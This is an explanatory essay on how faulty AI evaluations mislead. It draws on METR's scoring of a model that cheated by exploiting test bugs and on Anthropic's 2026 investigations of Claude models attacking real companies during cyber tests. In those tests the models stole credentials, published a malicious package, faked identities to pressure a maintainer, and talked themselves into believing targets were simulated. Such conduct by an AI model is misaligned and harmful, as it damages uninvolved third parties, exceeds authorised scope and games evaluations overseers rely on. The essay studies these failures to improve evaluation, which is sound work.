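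GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
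|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring what the model achieves when it follows the instructions. But this rule tends to underestimate what the model can do, because it treats a run that provides little evidence about the model's ability as proof of inability. Cursor's experiment suggests that this error could be large. Counting the cheating runs as successes tends to overestimate what the model can do, because it treats the same weak evidence as proof of ability.

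Leaving out the runs with cheating is neutral only if models cheat at random. A model may cheat more on tasks that are hard for it, and the remaining tasks would then be the ones it does well on. Leaving these runs out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

The result depended on the scoring rule, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It therefore relied on evidence from outside its own test, namely the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI, which developed the model, had supplied those benchmark scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

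### Can these figures serve as a base rate?

OpenAI's 30% and Epoch's 42% are shares of the tasks in a benchmark, so they can't replace the previous section's invented 10% chance that a grader was broken. An evaluator with a flagged result needs to know how often a whole test gives the wrong answer, which depends on how many tasks determine the result. A few bad tasks out of 500 hardly change an average, but if one success is enough to raise an alarm, a single bad task can trigger it.

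The benchmarks are also a poor sample of dangerous-capability tests. Most of them test ordinary programming, mathematics or office work, and they contain hundreds of tasks, too many to examine closely. A team testing for dangerous capabilities may check its few tasks more carefully, or build them in a hurry before a release. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed and the company wondered whether the benchmark was to blame. Audits that start from a suspicion will tend to find more faults than audits of randomly chosen tests. CVE-Bench and the Kimi K3 test do concern hacking, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

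Much published work can't be audited for setup errors because it doesn't report the settings used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models. Some models can reason at length before they answer, and users can switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models stated which setting the researchers had used.

The audits do support the weaker claim that serious faults are common, even in well-known tests that experts have checked, and that they change results in both directions. An evaluator who assumed before a test that the setup was almost certainly sound would be overconfident, whatever the result.

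### Selective auditing

Which faults auditors find depends on which results they examine. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model had failed, and the task faults it found mostly cause failures. A safety team that checks only results suggesting a dangerous capability will fix crediting errors, which overstate the capability, but miss masking errors, which hide it. The corrected results will then tend to make the model look safer than it is.

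Suppose evaluators run 100 tests, 40 on models that have the dangerous capability and 60 on models that lack it. Ten tests have a crediting error, which always produces an alarm, and another ten have a masking error, which always produces a clean result. Each error occurs at the same rate in both groups of models. The other 80 tests give the right result.

The 100 tests produce 42 alarms, 36 of them for capable models and 6 for incapable ones. Four capable models get a clean result because of a masking error. What happens next depends on what the evaluators audit:

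| What the evaluators do | Alarms left | Capable models missed | Incapable models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit nothing | 42 | 4 | 6 |
| Audit the alarms, and rerun the faulty tests correctly | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Audit the alarms, and record the faulty ones as clean | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Audit every test, and rerun the faulty ones correctly | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing the alarms and rerunning the faulty tests reduces the number of wrong results from ten to four. But all four remaining errors are clean results for capable models, and the number of alarms has fallen from slightly above the true figure of 40 to below it. Every correction was right, so someone reviewing them would find nothing to object to.

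If the evaluators record each faulty alarm as clean without rerunning the tests, they miss eight capable models, twice as many as they would have missed without an audit. This is because four of the ten faulty alarms were for models that had the capability, and the evaluators have cleared them.

The remedy is to audit clean results with the same checks and effort as alarms. If there are too many to audit them all, evaluators can check a random sample. If they check half of the 58 clean results in the example and find five masking errors, they should expect about five more in the other half. The checks must be able to find masking errors. In 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for cases in which Claude had reached outside systems, but a search like that would miss a run in which the target machine was broken and the model made no progress.

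Evaluators can also do much of this work before they test the model, when nobody has a result to defend. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver for each task to show that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct solution. Running a do-nothing agent, as they did on τ-bench, reveals crediting errors, because any task it passes awards undeserved credit. They also suggest checking trial runs for odd patterns. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they have probably found a shortcut.

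## Did the configuration error explain the Claude intrusions of 2026?

The Claude intrusions were access errors. The models did break into other organisations' systems, using an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the setup, but six weeks later, after experiments on the recorded runs, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

### The July explanation

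On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs.

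All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises like the practice-server test, each set in a fictional scenario. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with nearly the same name. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target, looked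 for alternatives, and broke into an unrelated company's application.

According to Anthropic, the models had been told that they had no internet access, so they assumed that anything they reached was part of the exercise, and the task required them to attack parts of the exercise. The company therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, a model acts against the aims or values that its developers tried to give it.

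Even in July, this explanation didn't fit all three incidents equally well. By Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

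### What changed in September

Anthropic reported a fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. In one of these runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model, which tried to give up eight times in all, later got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

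Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is some reassurance, but four incidents are a small sample for testing a search. A search that found only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and these four may have been easier to find than most, since earlier searches had already found them.

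Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The explanation had relied on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. In Pollock's terms, doubts about whether that reasoning is reliable undercut the explanation, but they don't show that the models knew the truth.

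Anthropic therefore needed other evidence to offer a different explanation. It now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

### How resampling separates the causes

Most of the new evidence comes from resampling. Anthropic cut a recorded transcript at a chosen point, changed or added one detail, and let the model continue from there many times. Another language model then graded whether each continuation contained the harmful act. If the harmful act appears more or less often after the change, the detail affected the model's behavior.

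This makes the July explanation testable. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is simulated, stronger evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

The method has weaknesses. The edits can look unnatural, and the model is continuing a run in which it may already have done harm, which could make further harm more likely. Anthropic also could not check every grade by hand. It trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually skew the rates for both versions.

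### Mythos 5

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies took 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as evidence of a real system for only 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation for 72% and did not address the question for the other 27%.

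Bias may not account for the whole gap. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and could ignore the issue. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, in which the evaluators falsely said there was no internet connection. That statement gave the original model a reason to think a realistic website was a good imitation, so it may explain part of the difference.

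The false statement does less to explain how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers saying they might peaked at about 88% shortly after the model settled on its plan, around action 70 of 1,881. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, while evidence that the internet was real grew.

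Anthropic then used resampling to test whether the model's view of its surroundings affected what it did. It edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the package, making the internet look more obviously real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. When Anthropic resampled from an earlier point in the run, the model acted outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of continuations, whether the added evidence suggested a real system, a fake one or neither.

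The July explanation predicted a fall. A defender of it could reply that a model may admit its target *might* be real and still think this unlikely. Another experiment partly supports that reply. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of the continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

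So the model's view of its surroundings did affect its behavior, but only when the evidence that they were real left no room for doubt. Otherwise, it acted as if everything were simulated. This is a reckless rule for an agent that could harm strangers, because even a modest chance that the target is real should be enough to make it stop and check. Mythos 5 never tested systematically whether it was on the real internet. In one follow-up exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was then going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Across all the cases in which it admitted some possibility of harm and was asked why it was going ahead, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

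In July, Anthropic suggested that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The September experiments partially support this. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule at the start of the prompt might have kept the model from forming its plan. But if three turns can weaken an instruction that much, evaluators shouldn't rely on one that the model read hundreds of actions earlier.

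Anthropic also examined the model with interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. The results included weak signs that the model had doubts it had not written down. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive because one of the tools can produce made-up explanations.

### Opus 4.7

A false belief that the target was simulated can't explain the attacks by Opus 4.7. When Anthropic paused its run and asked, the model answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. On average, it considered an arrangement between the company and the exercise's organisers the most likely explanation.

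Anthropic therefore varied the evidence about permission as well as the evidence that the company was real:

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Model only read pages or data | Model altered data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned the system | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
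| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The banner cut the more aggressive actions by nine-tenths, and the note ended all contact. The setup was therefore partly responsible for what Opus 4.7 did, because the name clash pointed the model towards a real company and the prompt set no limits on where it could look.

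But companies rarely post explicit prohibitions against intrusion, and the absence of one did not give the model permission. In the reruns, the question of ownership or authorisation came up unprompted in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, its answer was always that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

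### The research model

In July, the research model had looked like the reassuring case because it stopped on its own. Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised a real company's name, for up to ten actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the decision Anthropic had praised was unusual.

A low rate of stopping at one point doesn't mean the model would have carried on forever. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within the next 200. The chance could be much lower if its decisions are strongly correlated, so that a model that carries on once tends to keep doing so. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, a company can't tell from a single run whether a model stops reliably or just happened to stop that time.

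This model's conduct depended on whether it thought its target was real. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always backed off when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The July explanation therefore fits this model better than the other two, although the model also reached its false belief in a biased way. A separate copy judged that 66% of the evidence the model had gathered pointed to the real internet, but the model had read only 31% of it that way at the time.

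Another fault in the setup contributed. The model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model could not complete its task. Anthropic reran that part of the transcript and gave the model a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns in every rerun. A working way to end the task might also have prevented the January incident, but Anthropic has not rerun that transcript.

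### The same fault with different models

If the error fully explained the intrusions, replacing the model should make little difference. Anthropic tried this by giving other Claude models the same transcripts, cut just before a harmful step, and counting how often they held back on the next turn:

| Model continuing the transcript | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
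|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced it | About 23% | Near 0% | About 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

Mythos 5 usually went ahead at a point where Opus 5 never did. The open connection, the false prompt and all the earlier actions were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models. However, one scenario isn't enough to rank them, because Opus 5 went ahead almost every time in the research model's transcript. A single turn that follows another model's actions is also limited evidence of what a model would do in a run of its own.

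Anthropic found a possible cause in how it had trained Mythos 5. It had made two versions, one of which was trained on tasks it could not complete and rewarded only for accepting that it could not complete them. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. A later checkpoint, trained on a wider set of such tasks, averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but an effect of training on this behaviour is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on the test setup.

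### Recreating the test

Seven runs are too few to estimate how often models behave like this, so Anthropic simulated the situation. The models were given a capture-the-flag exercise on an imitation of the internet, and the only solution lay outside the stated scope. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

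The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than every older one. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, committed a severe act in only 22% of runs. In July, Anthropic had noticed more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that pattern doesn't appear in these figures.

The results also have a confound that better grading can't remove. In every run with a severe act, the model had said that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 thought the whole environment was simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but believed the people it met were bots or actors. Such conclusions were true in the simulation but had been false in the original incidents.

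The 82% could therefore mean either that Mythos 5 will attack real systems after convincing itself they are fake, or that it correctly detected a simulation and saw no harm in attacking it. Anthropic considers the second possibility less concerning, but still worries about a model that treats aggression as acceptable whenever it believes it is in a simulation, because models may be unable to reliably tell simulations from reality. The company could make the imitation more convincing, but it can't responsibly repeat the test on real victims. The accidental runs remain valuable evidence because the models in them wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated.

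### The British runs, with the internet on by design

Another set of tests had real internet access without any configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

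Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

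These runs show that Mythos 5 didn't need an accidentally open connection to behave this way. They don't isolate the error's effect, though, because AISI used a different exercise from Irregular's. The rates aren't comparable either. AISI's rate was nine in 43, or about one in five, while Anthropic's July search found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Those 141,006 runs cover several models and include every run that could have reached the internet, even those in which the model may never have come across a real target.

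The British findings also conflict with one of the more hopeful results from September. In the PyPI transcript, a plain statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. In the British case, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI stated clearly that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and the model attacked just as often. The two experiments used different transcripts and different wording, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Until that is known, evaluators shouldn't assume that this model will stop when told its target is real.

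### What the error explains

The open connection explains how the models reached real companies. Without it, they would first have had to break out of the test environment, as OpenAI's models did. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The intrusions are still evidence of ability, despite the configuration error. The models kept working for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and got into systems that their owners were actually using. But the targets limit what this evidence shows. Anthropic reported in July that the models had used basic techniques and had not exploited any complex vulnerabilities. As with the default password in the earlier example, success against such targets is weak evidence of any greater skill.

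The models' conduct is harder to assign to one cause. A broken grader can explain away a flag because it can produce one by itself. But breaking into a company required both an open connection and a model that attacked what it found there, so discovering the open connection gives no reason to doubt the model's role.

The setup would excuse a model only if a well-behaved model, given the same false information, would have done the same. Anthropic's July explanation amounted to claiming that it would have. That claim is weakest for Mythos 5, because other models held back at the same point and because Mythos 5 did similar things in Britain when internet access was enabled deliberately. It is stronger for Opus 4.7, which obeyed the limits missing from the prompt when they were stated explicitly, and for the research model, which gave up the task when it had a way to do so. For the early Opus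 4.6, the broken exit command counts in the model's favour, but nobody has published the reruns that would show how much.

If an intrusion required both an open connection and a reckless model, removing either would have prevented it, so it would be a mistake to assign each a percentage of the blame. Anthropic now cites both, describing a configuration error as the immediate cause and saying that it exposed a failure in the model's behaviour.

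### Was it only a flawed test?

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular puts more weight on the setup. It focuses on the test in which a fictional company name matched a real domain, which its staff missed when they checked the name. Irregular adds that the real site lacked several common security practices and was easy for most leading models to exploit. It concludes that the incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour.

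That conclusion is reasonable for capability, since an easy target can't separate strong models from middling ones, but it is less convincing for behaviour. Irregular reports that models from several of its customers were involved. If so, the behaviour isn't peculiar to Claude, but it is still a fault in the models. The models also differed widely in the reruns of this incident, where Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%. Irregular also has an interest in the question because it built the test.

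Some outside commentators saw only an engineering problem. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, called the July incidents "a clear design fault". He argued that models interact with the outside world only if people give them the access or tools. This fairly explains how the models could reach the outside world, but Moore was responding to the July report, before Anthropic had published any evidence that models with the same access behave differently.

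Other critics blamed the companies. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that many security professionals would see the safeguards as sloppy, and that a mainstream security firm could face lawsuits over similar mistakes. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko warned that AI companies whose agents hack real organisations could face criminal investigations. Both men were discussing who should answer for the harm, and a company can be fully responsible for leaving a connection open even if its model also behaved badly.

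### A company investigating itself

Almost all the detailed evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, chose the experiments and designed the graders. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that run, but the other analyses rely on transcripts it has not released. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

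The July explanation was convenient for Anthropic because it placed most of the fault in a test environment that another firm had built. Anthropic then replaced it with a less flattering one, which is some reason to take the new account seriously. But the new account also includes the claim that Anthropic's current models are better, which benefits the company, and on this point its summary is sometimes more favourable than its data. Anthropic states that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication. However, in its chart of attempts to escape a simulated sandbox, the older Sonnet 4.6 is higher, at 70% against 59%, and in the simulated Hugging Face scenario, all the production models tied at zero.

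The fourth incident is another reason to want outside investigators. Anthropic missed it in July and found it only while preparing material for METR. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the first three hacks because it started looking for them.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents. It includes transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. A separate METR review from 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only Anthropic's internal risk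 report from August as its source, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. That review therefore can't serve as an independent check on the resampling results.

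## What have physics, radiotherapy and drug testing learned from results blamed on a fault?

In July, Anthropic attributed the Claude intrusions to a fault that was real and needed fixing, but this explanation was incomplete. Investigators in other fields have also had to decide whether a fault they had found was the cause of an alarming result. In two well-documented cases, one in physics and one in radiotherapy, later events showed whether they were right. Drug regulators face this problem routinely and have written rules for it.

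### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, tiny particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to travel faster than light. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, sent the neutrinos 730 km through the ground to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, with an uncertainty of about 8 ns from statistics and a similar amount from the equipment. In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), the team's spokesperson said months of checks had found no instrumental effect that could explain the result.

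The first repeat of the measurement also gave about 60 ns. In the original runs, each burst of protons that produced the neutrinos lasted 10.5 microseconds. The physicists couldn't tell when within a burst a given neutrino had set out, so they had to match the pattern of some 15,000 arrivals to the shape of the bursts. For the repeat, in the autumn of 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 ns long, which let the team match each of about 20 neutrinos to its own pulse. This ruled out an error in the statistical matching, but not a fault in OPERA's clock, which the repeat also used.

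The fault was in the timing system. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a time signal through 8.3 km of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock underground. In the corrected version of their paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, report how long the signal took:

| When the team measured the delay | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 ns |
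| 2011, before reconnecting the fibre | 41,068.6 ns |
| 2011, after reconnecting the fibre | 40,994.1 ns |

An optical cable was not properly connected, so less light reached the detector circuit and it responded more slowly. The underground clock therefore ran about 73 ns late and gave each neutrino an arrival time about 73 ns too early. The physicists recreated the fault by screwing the connectors in wrongly, which added a delay of about 74 ns.

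They found a second fault that worked in the opposite direction. The master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. The clock restarted its count every 0.6 seconds, so by the end of each cycle it was about 74 ns ahead, which made neutrinos seem to arrive late. The error for each neutrino depended on when in the cycle it arrived.

With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with an uncertainty of about 7 ns from statistics and 8 ns from the equipment, which is consistent with the speed of light. Correcting only the fibre delay would have changed the result from 57.8 ns early to about 15 ns late, so the clock correction, together with any smaller adjustments, must have made it about 22 ns earlier. But 15 ns late would also have been roughly consistent with the speed of light, given a combined uncertainty of about 11 ns. A team that wanted only to remove the anomaly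 could have stopped after correcting the fibre delay and missed the clock fault.

### Was the loose fibre really the cause?

When news of the two faults came out in February 2012, the physicist Matt Strassler argued that OPERA had found possible causes but had not yet shown that they were responsible. Strassler (2012), in *Finally An OPERA Plot that Makes Some Sense*, also pointed out that a connector can move whenever someone works near it. Yet three years of data and a two-week run at the end had both given a shift of about 60 ns, which suggested a much more stable fault.

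*Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) answered this objection using particles that did not come from CERN. Cosmic rays produce particles called muons, and some of these travel almost horizontally through the mountain and cross both OPERA and LVD, a second detector about 160 m away in the same underground laboratory. The study compared the two detectors' times for 306 of these muons, recorded between 2007 and 2012. OPERA's times were off by 73 ns, give or take 9 ns, from August 2008 until December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. All the neutrino data behind the original claim came from that period. The bad connection had therefore been stable while those data were collected, and the size of the shift agreed with the direct measurement of the fibre.

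ICARUS, another detector in the same beam, made its own timing measurement using only seven neutrinos from the short pulses of 2011. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that these arrived on average 0.3 ns earlier than light would have, with a combined uncertainty of about 10 ns. The 58 ns effect OPERA had claimed was more than five times that uncertainty, so seven neutrinos were enough to contradict it.

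The two measurements were only partly independent. ICARUS had its own detector and its own calibrated underground fibre, but it used the GPS link that OPERA and CERN had installed between the two sites. If an error in that link had produced the 58 ns, ICARUS should have measured it too. Its normal result therefore suggested that the fault was in equipment that only OPERA used.

Strassler had written that OPERA would need to rerun the experiment with the problems fixed. He also set out in advance what the possible results would mean. If several detectors found no shift, the results would not challenge relativity. If OPERA alone still found a shift of about 60 ns, the team would have missed the real fault. If all the detectors found the same shift, physicists would have to take it seriously.

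OPERA had upgraded its timing system before the rerun in May 2012. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) found that the neutrinos arrived 0.6 ns earlier than light would have, with a total uncertainty of about 3 ns. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported that the 25 neutrinos ICARUS recorded arrived 0.1 ns early on average, with a similar uncertainty. CERN announced in June that all four experiments at Gran Sasso had measured speeds consistent with that of light.

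OPERA supports a strict rule for accepting a fault as the full explanation of an anomaly. Investigators should be able to produce and remove the fault at will, and its measured effect should match the anomaly in size and timing. The corrected equipment should then give a normal result in a test that could have shown the anomaly again.

### A repair that did not stop the overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how this happened. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete.

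The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and the computer used microswitches to detect the turntable's position. If the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received a radiation overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected a microswitch had briefly failed. They found that one wrong signal could make the computer register the wrong turntable position, and they changed the design to prevent this. AECL then claimed that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer, even though it had not established what had caused the overdose.

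By September 1985, the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had been modified. That December, Leveson and Turner report, a woman treated there developed striped reddening of the skin on her hip. The hospital continued her treatment, and nobody recognised the malfunction until investigators understood later accidents. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986, and another Yakima patient did in January 1987. Four of the six known overdoses therefore happened after AECL announced its repair.

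The microswitch was a convincing explanation because a turntable in the wrong position could cause this kind of injury. The switch did have a weakness, and AECL was right to fix it. But AECL had shown only that the fault could have caused the Hamilton overdose, not that it did. Its engineers had never reproduced the overdose, so they could not check whether their repair prevented it.

The factor of 100,000 made this gap harder to see. It might have been a fair estimate of how much less often a switch failure would mislead the computer, but it did not account for the other ways the machine could overdose a patient, and those led to the later accidents. Leveson and Turner attribute the overdoses mainly to software errors and to AECL's poor software engineering. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis had left out the software, and when problems appeared, investigators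 assumed a hardware cause and examined only the hardware.

Tests that found no fault also misled people. After the first overdose in Tyler, engineers tested the machine and could not reproduce the error, so the hospital began treating patients with it again. The second overdose followed within days. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator then found that they could trigger the error by correcting the treatment settings very quickly. The engineers had missed it because they had not typed fast enough.

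An AI retest can miss the trigger in the same way. Mythos 5 published its malicious package only after about 1,400 actions, so a retest that stopped after 200 might end too early to show the behaviour. To show that a repair worked, evaluators should first reproduce the flagged behaviour, then make the repair and check whether the behaviour stops. If they can't reproduce it, the repair may still be worth making, but they won't know whether it addressed the cause.

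### How many times may a laboratory repeat a failed test?

Drug makers test samples from each batch before they sell it. Suppose a tablet should contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount of its active ingredient, and the laboratory measures 89%. This result is out of specification. The batch may be bad, or a chemist may have made a mistake, and the company has an interest in finding a mistake.

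The question reached the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (1993), a case between the US government and a maker of generic drugs. The court's opinion includes separate findings on failure investigations, outliers, retesting and averaging. *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that the ruling relied heavily on the court's interpretation of what manufacturing rules require of laboratory tests and failure investigations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then added relevant parts of the ruling to its guide for laboratory inspectors.

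A consent order later required Barr to report its out-of-specification results to the FDA. Pink Sheet reports that the only exception was results the company had clearly documented as laboratory error. Barr had to report a failure even if it blamed the equipment or the operator, or could not determine the cause. The report was due three working days after Barr determined the cause or 30 days after the first result, whichever came sooner, so an unfinished investigation could not delay it indefinitely.

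The FDA published guidance on such results in 2006 and revised it in 2022. The current version, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, is not itself legally binding, but it explains how the agency thinks companies should investigate.

The central idea is an assignable cause, a specific event in the test, such as a spilled solution, that can reasonably account for the result. A laboratory may invalidate a result only if someone has observed and documented such an event. Investigators should begin before anyone throws the test material away, so that they can test their suspicions on it. If they suspect a temporary instrument fault, for instance, they can rerun the same solution.

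What happens next depends on what the investigation finds:

- If it clearly establishes a laboratory error, the retest result replaces the original, but the laboratory keeps the original data and records an explanation.
- If it confirms the failure, the company should reject the batch and check whether other batches have the same problem.
- If it finds no cause and does not confirm the failure, the original result still counts in full when the company decides what to do with the batch.

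The third rule prevents a company from discarding a failure merely because later tests went well, but the company can sometimes still release the batch. The FDA gives an example in which the first result is 89.5%, just below the limit, and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. If a thorough investigation finds no problem in the laboratory or the factory, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests, the company might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong, though it should still err on the side of caution.

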